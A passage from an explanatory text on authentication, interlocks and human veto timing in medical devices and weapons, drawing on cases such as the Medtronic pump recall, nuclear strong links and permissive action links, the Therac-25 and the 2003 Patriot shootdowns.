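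Medtronic could not fix these models with an update, so it recalled them in June 2019 and offered patients different pumps. About 4,000 people in the United States were using the recalled models, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019). *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT723K Insulin Pump* (2020), FDA's entry for one of the models, gives the cause as "device design". Medtronic wrote to customers again in January 2023, and the entry lists the recall as still open.

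Until their replacements arrived, patients had to rely on precautions such as watching for alerts and cancelling doses they had not asked for. The FDA also told them not to share their pump's serial number. But CISA had already warned in its advisory on the remotes that a skilled eavesdropper could pick up serial numbers from the unencrypted radio traffic, so the number could not serve as a secret key.

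The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaw, but this is only weak evidence that nobody exploited it. A pump that can't distinguish a stranger's command from its owner's can't record which of them sent it, and low blood sugar has many ordinary causes. Attacks on large numbers of people were unlikely, because an attacker needed considerable skill and had to be near the patient.

### Letting the emergency doctor in

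An implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it falls into a dangerous rhythm, is much harder to replace than an insulin pump. Doctors adjust the implant by radio with an external device called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) tested the security of a model that had reached the US market in 2003. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) reports that Halperin's team could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the treatment and induce fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that can kill within minutes.

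Authentication is harder to add to an implant than to a bedside pump because every radio message and calculation drains the battery a little. The battery has to last for years, and replacing it requires surgery. Recognising a genuine programmer also isn't enough, because if an implant accepts every programmer that the manufacturer sells, a stolen one will work as well as a hospital's. In slides about their study, the adversaries that Halperin and colleagues consider include one who has a commercial programmer.

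A strict lock would create a new danger. If a patient collapses in a foreign city, the doctor who treats her there won't have the key to her implant. But any rule that admits an unknown doctor could also admit someone who imitates one. Researchers and designers have considered several compromises:

- **Proximity.** The implant accepts an unknown programmer only from a few centimetres away. If it judges distance by signal strength, a powerful transmitter further off can seem close. Measuring the signal's travel time is more reliable but needs more complex electronics. A stranger on a crowded train may really be that close.
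- **Touch.** The programmer has to be in contact with the patient's skin. Most people would notice this, but not if they were asleep, sedated or unconscious.
- **An audible alert.** The implant beeps or vibrates when someone begins to reprogram it. The patient can move away, if she hears the alert and knows what it means. The alert itself blocks nothing.
- **A bracelet.** The implant ignores unknown programmers while the patient wears the bracelet, and a doctor can simply take it off. The protection disappears if she forgets to put it on or if interference hides its signal from the implant.
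- **An override with a record.** Any doctor can open an emergency mode, and the implant records who used it and what they changed. The record may deter hospital staff who abuse the override, but it will do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

These methods work better together, and limiting what the emergency mode can do also helps. Many implanted defibrillators already have a simple version of this limited mode. A doctor at the patient's side holds a magnet over the implant to suspend the shocks, and they become available again when she takes it away. An emergency mode could similarly let a doctor read the settings and pause treatment, while permanent changes would still need the hospital's key.

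Medical emergencies are far more common than attacks on implants, so if designers have to err, they should probably err towards admitting doctors.

### Who can give orders to a drone

A weapon has less need for emergency access than a pump, because a drone that rejects an unknown commander usually does less harm than one that obeys an enemy. Otherwise, their command links are protected in much the same way. The drone checks an authentication tag and a counter on every message, and encryption hides the contents. Encryption alone isn't enough because, with some methods, an attacker who can't read a message can still alter parts of it without the receiver noticing.

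Commands on the same link need different levels of authentication. A drone may receive 20 steering commands a second, each of which soon replaces the last, so it can ignore a late one. A 64-bit authentication tag on each adds 1,280 bits a second, which a narrow radio link may struggle to carry. An order to release a weapon is irreversible, and rare enough to use a longer tag, a separate key and a nonce without noticeably slowing the link. With separate keys, someone who gains control of the steering still can't fire the weapon.

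Crews also hand drones over from one ground station to another during long flights. The drone has to switch from the old station's key to the new one's at an agreed moment, or the two stations could give it conflicting orders. An enemy may capture a drone, so each one needs its own keys, which the crew should replace before every mission.

### The Army's command prototype

Once someone has logged in, safety depends on what the system allows that person to do. The US Army had a problem with these permissions in its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Soldiers have used it to direct artillery. The weapons company Anduril is building it under a $100 million contract, with the data company Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

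An internal memo of 5 September 2025, signed by the technology official Gabriele Chiulli, said the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), the memo found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and that the system kept no log of what they did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

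Under these conditions, an intruder with a low-ranking soldier's login would have had the same access as one with a general's, and the Army could not have traced his actions. A tag on each message would not have helped, because his messages would have come from a valid account. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes the memo's criticism of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

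Anduril replied that the memo described an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped sort and reduce such weaknesses. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, says in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company switched on existing software features that the initial prototype had not used.

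Luckey's explanation is plausible and means the repair may have been quick, but it also confirms that the prototype ran without those features. He gave no date, so his statement doesn't establish whether the controls were on by that September, when soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions in an exercise with the system. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said officials should have raised the problems in conversation. Without a written finding, it would be harder to check later whether the Army had fixed each fault, though talking may well be faster.

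In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials say that by August 2026 every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before joining the system. In one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated the application. The U.S. Army says a division also used the system under simulated cyber and electronic attack in May. These are the Army's own accounts. *Army Modernization* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that an Army evaluation of tests early in the year did not review the system's vulnerabilities and left that to later events. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions by the end of fiscal year 2032.

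The tests also showed that security can get in a soldier's way. According to Axios, an earlier version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly, with combat gloves on and in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers change it so that soldiers log in once and other controls run in the background. A single login is sensible for reading a map, but it could let anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet act as its owner. An order to fire should therefore still require a fresh confirmation, such as a short code or a touch of a personal token.

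### When two approvals are worth more than one

Requiring two people to approve an action limits the damage a single account can do. Nuclear forces use this rule alongside codes that keep a weapon locked, and many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. In an electronic system, each person approves with a separate key, and the receiver acts only if it finds a valid tag from each key for the same action.

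As with two channels of information, the benefit depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose each, working alone, would approve one bad request in 100. If their errors are independent, both will approve one in 10,000. But if the second person can see that the first has approved, and therefore accepts half of the bad requests that reach him, both will approve one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

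Two approvers may fail together because they see the same false information, because one is the other's commander, or because they share a password. An administrator who can create accounts for both can also supply both approvals alone. To keep the approvals independent, the system can hide the first decision until the second person has decided, and show each person data from a different source. In a hospital, the second nurse should calculate the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer.

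Requiring two people to approve a command makes it more likely that the command can't be approved when it is needed. If each person is available 95% of the time, independently of the other, both are available only about 90% of the time. If any two of three people can approve, enough of them are available about 99% of the time, but an attacker can choose which two to deceive. Stopping an action should not require two people. A system can require two people to start an action and let either of them stop it.

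### What a log can prove afterwards

A log records who ordered what and when, but an intruder or a dishonest employee may want to rewrite it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible because each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41.

A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries. The system therefore has to regularly send the newest fingerprint to a place that this person can't alter, such as another department's computer. If it does this once an hour, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of entries without leaving a trace.

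The type of key also affects what an investigator can prove from the log. A pump and a nursing station that share a key can both produce the same tag, so a tag in the log doesn't show which of them created the command. A digital signature does, because only the sender holds the signing key. But the signature identifies the key, not the person using it, so if a whole shift uses one login, the investigator can tell only that someone on the shift approved the dose.

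A log is also more useful if it includes what the operator saw. If it records only "strike approved at 14:02", investigators can't tell whether she was careless or deceived. They also need the picture on her screen, the age of its data and any warnings. The recordings from the USS Vincennes let investigators compare the crew's reports with the ship's data.

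## Interlocks and tamper protection inside the weapon or device

A properly authenticated command can still be wrong or malicious, so the machine needs a check that doesn't depend on the sender. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks an action until certain conditions hold, regardless of commands from other software. It protects best when it is right next to the physical effect. If a nursing station compares each dose with a limit, an intruder who controls the station can switch off the comparison or send a command that skips it. The intruder can't do either to a separate circuit inside the pump that measures the motor's speed and cuts the power above 100 millilitres an hour, because every command has to act through the motor. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a set of slides about the coded locks on nuclear weapons, draws the same lesson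 for computer security, which is to find the one path that every action must take and block it.

The circuit is independent only if it has its own sensor and stores its limit where the pump's main software can't change it. An interlock limits the harm a wrong order can do, but it can't detect a wrong dose below its limit. This circuit would have let through the error in the earlier example, where a tired nurse typed 50 instead of 5.

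### Strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapons have some of the most carefully designed interlocks, and their engineers have published the design principles. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage. Weaver, an engineer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

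Many switches of this kind ran on small motors powered by 28 volts from the aircraft. Only the crew was supposed to send that voltage, but a loose wire could also supply it after a crash. Investigators also found that some bombs had flown with the switch already in the armed position because of short circuits or human error.

Sandia's engineers responded with a design that has three main parts. A metal barrier keeps electrical energy away from the components that set off the explosion. A *strong link*, a tough mechanical switch, lets the arming signal through the barrier and stays in its safe position if an accident destroys it. A *weak link* is a component the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident, for example because it contains a material that melts well before the barrier gives way. In a fuel fire, the weak link should therefore fail while the strong link still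 holds. Sandia Lab News (2013) dates the first strong links to the 1960s.

Since 1968 the American standard has allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion per accident. Designers can't run enough crash tests to measure a probability that small, so they use two separate sets of protection, aim for each to fail less than once in a thousand accidents, and multiply the two figures. Multiplying is valid only if the two sets fail independently, which Weaver warns becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

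### The unique signal

A strong link opens only when it receives a *unique signal*, a sequence of 24 steps, each of type A or type B. Each correct step moves the mechanism forward one position, and a single wrong step locks it in the safe state.

If stray electricity produced As and Bs like a fair coin, the chance of getting all 24 right would be 2^-24, or about one in 17 million. But accidents produce biased signals. A damaged cable may deliver almost nothing but As, and a wire swinging between two contacts may alternate between A and B. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, therefore looked for patterns that stay improbable even under the most unfavourable bias.

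If an accident produces A with probability *p* at every step, a pattern with *a* As and *b* Bs appears with probability *p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^*b*. This probability is highest when *p* equals the share of As in the pattern. A pattern made almost entirely of As is dangerous because an accident that favours A will often produce it. A good pattern has 12 As and 12 Bs. It should also contain the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB about equally often, so that a tendency to repeat or alternate doesn't make the pattern more likely.

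Their formula gives the following results if the first step is already correct and each later step in the accident may depend on the one before.

| Pattern | Chance if A and B are equally likely | Chance under the worst bias |
|---|---|---|
| 23 As followed by one B | 6 × 10^-8 | About 0.016 |
| A and B alternating | 6 × 10^-8 | 1 |
| 12 As and 12 Bs with balanced pairs | 6 × 10^-8 | About 1.2 × 10^-7 |

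(The middle column includes the first step, which accounts for nearly all the difference between the two figures in the last row.)

Even for a good pattern, the real risk is higher than the coin-toss figure. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, explains that each step in an accident may depend on more than the one before it, and that crushed metal or stray current may bypass the strong link without producing any pattern. Sandia chose 24 steps partly to leave a margin for such possibilities. If the true chance of producing the pattern were a thousand times the coin-toss figure, it would be 6 × 10^-5, still well below the one in a thousand allowed for each set of protection.

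The lock-up after one wrong step matters as much as the length of the pattern. One early strong link could be reset remotely, so an electrical fault might have produced repeated attempts. Sandia assumed that such a fault could last 30 days and used a 47-step pattern. At an illustrative rate of one attempt a second, 30 days would allow about 2.6 million attempts. If the attempts were random, the probability of finding the pattern would be about 14% for 24 steps, but only about 2 × 10^-8 for 47 steps.

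None of this protects against someone who knows the 24-step pattern and can reach the input. The calculation assumes that the signal is produced without knowledge of the pattern, but this person would get every step right on the first attempt and so never trigger the lock-up. Spray and Cooper write that the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, and Bellovin calls the unique signal "a safety system, not a security system".

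The way the crew enters the signal can also undo the protection. The weapon must not hold the pattern before the crew deliberately arms it, because a computer with all 24 steps in memory could send them after a single fault. One design Cooper advises against generates 48 steps from five keystrokes. Five keystrokes on a ten-digit keypad allow only 100,000 combinations, so the 48 steps would look far safer than they were.

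### Permissive action links

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called *permissive action links*, for the American nuclear weapons spread among NATO allies, to prevent unauthorized use. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) quotes a report by Kennedy's science adviser that described how one aircraft was guarded at the time. It stood on a German runway, loaded with working nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit and an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine as the only sign of American control.

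The codes grew from four digits to six and later to 12. Bellovin adds that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. Much of the protection comes from this limit, because without it a thief who tried a four-digit code every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours to find the right one. With a 12-digit code and, say, ten permitted attempts, the thief's chance of success would be one in 100 billion.

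A thief could also try to get around the lock, so designers bury it deep in the weapon, on a path that any detonation must use. They wanted to ensure that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. Outsiders can't verify whether they succeeded. Bellovin thinks early versions could be bypassed with difficulty and the newest apparently can't be, but he has never had a security clearance and stresses that he knows nothing definite about how the locks work.

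The lock also depends on its code staying secret. Anderson cites a claim by the nuclear-weapons analyst Bruce Blair that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's land-based missiles, left their authorisation codes at eight zeros until 1977. Others say this was a different code. It is clearer that the change was slow. Twenty years after development began, about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks.

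Three conditions must hold before an American warhead can detonate. The president or a lawful successor must have authorised its use, its sensors must have detected the right environment (such as the acceleration of an artillery shell), and the commander on the spot must have signalled a clear intent. The coded lock enforces the authorisation, and the unique signal conveys the intent.

### Separate signals to arm and fire

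A remotely operated gun can use a similar division. *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), a patent, describes a robotic vehicle whose weapon fires only if its fire control system receives three signals. The activation signal shows that the operator has handed control to the targeting computer. The arming signal shows that she has approved an engagement and chosen a weapon. The targeting computer sends the trigger signal once it has locked onto the target.

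The arming signal starts at a physical switch on the operator's station. It passes through a hardware barrier at the station, crosses the network, and passes through a matching barrier on the vehicle. The targeting computer can produce a trigger signal but not an arming signal, so malicious software on that computer can't fire the weapon unless the operator has armed it. The vehicle also measures the state of its arming circuit and reports it back, so the operator can see whether the weapon is armed.

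If one unit fails, the others are supposed to prevent unintended firing. This is plausible for random faults but less so for an attack. The targeting computer supplies the pictures and positions that the operator relies on, and it also checks before firing that it is still tracking the target she approved. An attacker who controlled that computer could therefore show her one vehicle and strike another, as described earlier, with all three signals present. A separate unit that compared the approved position with the direction of the gun would make this harder.

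Several barriers can give less protection than their number suggests. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the mistake, by storage staff, two groups of ground crew, a control centre and the aircraft's navigator. People skipped some checks, did others carelessly, or worked from an outdated schedule. If five checks each missed one error in ten and failed independently, together they would miss only one in 100,000. But, as with two approvers, people who expect a colleague to check tend to check less themselves.

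### The Therac-25

In the best-known medical case, designers removed an interlock. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than usual at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. If the target wasn't there, the full beam hit the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that prevented this, but the Therac-25 relied on software instead.

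Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six known patients, several of whom died. The software-safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account in 1993. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The screen showed the corrected prescription, but part of the software had not registered the change, so it set up the machine incorrectly. After the beam fired, the operator saw only "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. Such messages were common and usually harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

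An accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter read zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it regularly wrapped around to zero.

The Therac-20's software contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks shut off the beam, so the fault blew fuses instead of injuring patients. Besides many software corrections, the Therac-25 repairs added an independent circuit to shut off the beam and a separate sensor for the turntable. Correcting only the known software errors would have left patients exposed to undiscovered errors and deliberate tampering.

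### Soft and hard dose limits

Many modern infusion pumps contain a drug library, a file of dose limits that the hospital's pharmacists set for each drug. If a nurse enters a dose above the *soft limit*, the pump gives a warning that she can override, but if the dose is above the *hard limit*, the pump will not start until she lowers it.

Suppose patients usually need 2 to 6 milligrams of a drug an hour, and the pharmacists set a soft limit of 8 and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5 can't start the pump. If she types 15, the pump warns her, and the patient's safety depends on whether she reads the warning or dismisses it out of habit.

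Hospitals can count how often staff override soft limits, but the rate alone is a poor measure of safety. In a hypothetical ward, the pump issues 100 warnings, four of them for real errors. The nurses correctly override the other 96, but they also override two of the errors. Their override rate is 98%, yet the warnings have caught half the errors. In a second ward with the same warnings, the nurses override them all, a rate of 100%, and catch none of the errors. Someone has to review the overridden doses to tell the wards apart. If nearly all the doses were appropriate, the pharmacists should probably raise the limit so that the remaining warnings stand out.

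Dose limits have other gaps. A nurse in a hurry may be able to run the pump in a basic mode that doesn't use the drug library. The limits also apply to the dose that the pump calculates, so they would have given no warning in the earlier example of the altered concentration. A nurse can't override a hard limit, but someone who can replace the drug library can set that limit to any value.

### Secure boot, signed updates and tamper sensors

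Any interlock that relies on software or a stored limit needs protection against having either one replaced. *Secure boot* provides some of this protection each time the device starts. A small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on. The device doesn't run any software that fails its check. CISA's security tenets extend this rule to configuration files, which would include a drug library, because genuine software with forged settings can be as dangerous as forged software. Small devices can do these checks too. By 2015, some very simple chips could check a signature in a few seconds.

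*Signed updates* apply the same test before the device installs new software. An attacker could still install an old version that the manufacturer signed but that has a known flaw. The device should therefore also refuse any update with a lower version number than its current software, with a controlled exception for technicians who need to undo a faulty update.

Both methods depend on keys. The public key that the device uses to check signatures must be impossible to replace, because an attacker who substitutes his own can sign software that the device will accept. The manufacturer must also keep its signing key secret. In a fictional scenario in the tenets, a saboteur employed at a garage uses signing credentials stolen from a manufacturer to install altered braking software in taxis. The manufacturer discovers the theft only after the attack.

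Tamper sensors respond to physical interference, such as someone opening or drilling into the case. In nuclear control devices, they respond by destroying the codes. Anderson describes tests of one such device in which chip fragments a millimetre across survived the protective explosion. Engineers then rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart on the chip.

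A bedside pump needs a less drastic response to tampering, because a sensor that erased the pump's memory during an infusion could kill the patient. The pump could instead sound an alarm, record the event and refuse to start another infusion until a technician has inspected it.

| Safeguard | What it detects or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Altered software when the device starts | Flaws in genuine software, and changes made in memory after the start |
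| Signed updates | Updates from anyone without the signing key | Updates signed with a stolen key or by a dishonest employee |
| Protected keys | Copying or replacement of the keys | An intruder who makes the device use its key for him |
| Tamper sensors | Opening or drilling of the case | Attacks over the network, and alterations made before anyone fitted the sensor |

The Therac-25's software would have passed all these checks. It was the manufacturer's own software, unaltered, and it was wrong.

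### Devices that cannot be updated

Many older devices have no secure way to accept new software, or lack the computing power to check a signature. For these, CISA's tenets recommend an early replacement date, with short extensions if no suitable substitute exists. Even when an update is possible, replacing all the software on a small battery-powered device may use up months or years of its battery life, and in the worst case more than half of it, so a patient with an implant would need surgery sooner. The device also has to keep working if the update stops halfway.

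Until a replacement arrives, a hospital can put a newer device between the old one and the network. This gateway can check signatures for the old device and block every kind of message the old device doesn't need. It can't protect against someone at the bedside or a computer already connected behind it. Disconnecting the old device from the network is safer, but the tenets warn against treating isolation as a complete defence, because staff still bring laptops and memory sticks to isolated devices.

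Replacing equipment takes time even when money is plentiful and the danger is extreme. Weaver reports that in 1990, more than two decades after engineers proposed the new nuclear safety design, only half of the American stockpile had it. Because old equipment stays in use for so long, there is good reason to build in simple hardware limits from the beginning. A circuit that cuts power to a pump's motor above a fixed speed will do the same job in 20 years, even if ways to break into the pump's software are widely known by then.

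### When an interlock blocks a needed action

Every interlock can also block an action that someone needs. Nuclear engineers call this the "always/never" problem. The weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise, but each part added to prevent accidental or unauthorized use is one more part that can break. The US Army resisted an additional safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

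The objection is sound, and how much it matters depends on how often people need the action. Suppose a device has three interlocks, each of which wrongly blocks one valid order in 1,000. About 0.3% of valid orders then fail. For a bomb that nobody may ever use, this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of preventing an accidental explosion. An emergency defibrillator with the same interlocks, used on 10,000 patients in cardiac arrest, would leave about 30 of them without a shock. The interlocks would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worth including.

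Hard limits therefore belong at doses that have no, or almost no, legitimate use. Between the usual dose and that level, a soft limit is better, because a patient who has built up tolerance to a painkiller may need a dose that would kill someone else. Staff should be able to override the soft limit quickly, and the pump should record the override. If the hard limit is wrong for a patient, staff need another approved way to give the drug, because otherwise they will improvise.

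An interlock can sometimes make a system more usable. American generals had opposed permissive action links, partly because they feared the links would make weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, they changed their minds when they saw that locked weapons could be stationed near the front line, where Soviet troops might capture them but couldn't use them.

In other cases, the conflict has no complete solution. The British government worried that if an attack killed the American president and every lawful successor, a submarine that needed a code from outside could not fire back. According to Anderson, British submarines therefore carry what they need to arm their missiles in safes on board, along with a letter of instructions from the prime minister. This prevents an enemy from disarming the submarine by destroying the government, but it also means that no external lock can stop the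 officers on board if they agree to fire.

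## Stopping the system in time

Interlocks catch only the errors that their designers foresaw. For the rest, an on-the-loop system relies on its supervisor, whose power to stop it is useful only if she can exercise it in the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time to effect

Timing starts when the system detects what it will act on. Transmission includes the time the machine takes to carry out the stop command. The time to effect ends at the last moment when stopping still prevents the harm, which is the moment of firing for a gun and shortly before impact for a missile that its crew can abort in flight.

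### How a delay removes a veto

Suppose an air-defence battery detects an object 15 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 50 seconds. The crew has set the battery to fire automatically, but the operator can abort the interceptor in flight if she realises that the object is a friendly aircraft. To give her as much time as possible, assume that the interceptor reaches the object just before the object reaches the battery.

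She takes 6 seconds to notice the object on her screen, 18 to check what it is and 10 to decide. Her order takes another 5 seconds to reach the interceptor and take effect. The total is 39 seconds, which leaves a margin of 11.

Now suppose the process takes 12 seconds longer because a jammer forces the radio to resend messages or false contacts hide the real one. The operator still makes the right decision, and the interceptor would still accept her order as genuine, but the order takes effect one second too late. Nobody has forged a command or broken into the system, and a test of the abort button would find nothing wrong.

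| Situation | Time to effect | Time to stop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 50 s | 39 s | 11 s |
| 12-second delay | 50 s | 51 s | −1 s |
| Radar detects the object at 12 km | 40 s | 39 s | 1 s |
| Object flies at 600 m/s | 25 s | 39 s | −14 s |
| Interceptor hits the object 5 km away | 33 s | 39 s | −6 s |

The last row is the most realistic, because a battery that waits until the object is overhead has no chance of a second shot. Firing earlier protects the battery better but gives the operator less time. In this case, she could not have vetoed the shot even without interference.

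Response times also vary. If the operator's total time is normally distributed with a mean of 39 seconds and a standard deviation of 8, she will miss the 50-second deadline about 8% of the time, or about 55% of the time with the 12-second delay. Designers therefore need to know how long slow responses take, as well as the average.

A closed-loop insulin pump, which adjusts its own dose according to a glucose sensor, gives its user much longer to intervene. Suppose her blood sugar is 130 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 2 a minute because the pump has delivered too much insulin. It will reach 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 30 minutes. The sensor may take 5 minutes to show the fall, she may need 5 more to notice the alarm and eat some sugar, and the sugar takes perhaps 15 minutes to work. That leaves a margin of 5 minutes. A 12-second delay would use only 4% of it, but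 sleeping through the alarm for half an hour would use all of it. Stopping the pump is not enough, because the insulin already under her skin keeps working for hours.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot can't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

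Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that the Army's first guidance advised against automatic mode because Patriot worked much lower, where the air is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the apparent success made the Army complacent.

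The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent an automatic IFF (identification friend or foe) radio query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

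The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the very broad description of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had little information about the surrounding airspace.

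The Ministry of Defence believes that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews had learned in training to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", which left less time for a reclassification that might have saved the aircraft. Waiting would also have been risky, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

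After this, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April a Patriot missile nevertheless destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of this second case differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which agreed. A second battery then made the same mistake, and each report made everyone more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

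In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track, and the officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

The two versions differ on what the batteries had detected and whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley's fits the standby arrangement better and explains how an officer could fire without meaning to, but he published it 14 years later, and his earlier reports describe the F/A-18 simply as misclassified. If he is right, the improvised stop control was dangerous because releasing it was the same as ordering the battery to fire.

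An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this reasoning hindsight. Whether the board was fair depends on how many seconds the officer had to act on the evidence once he realised that a launcher had fired. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

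A system can seem reliable and still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft out of 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But American batteries engaged targets only 11 times in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. An operator who knows only that the system almost never misidentifies an aircraft will trust it too much when it reports a missile.

The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley adds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that prewar tests had already revealed misclassified aircraft, but crew training never covered the problem. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

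The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, explains that while Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. Trainees also learned to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

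Hawley doubts that more supervision can solve the problem by itself. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, though he accepts that a mass missile attack may leave no alternative to automatic fire.

A compromise that requires human consent to fire on aircraft but allows automatic fire on ballistic missiles would help only if a second source, such as another radar, first had to confirm the target's classification. Patriot had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so without that confirmation the rule would have allowed automatic fire in the case that most needed a human check.

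Referring the decision to a higher headquarters can also take too long. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

Human approval does not guarantee a correct decision, even when the crew itself decides to fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, mistaking it for an anti-ship missile (TWZ, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both airmen ejected and survived. The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) attributes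 the error partly to rushed training and failed equipment. The ship had also fired at a second F/A-18, but that missile deactivated before impact (The Washington Times, 2025).

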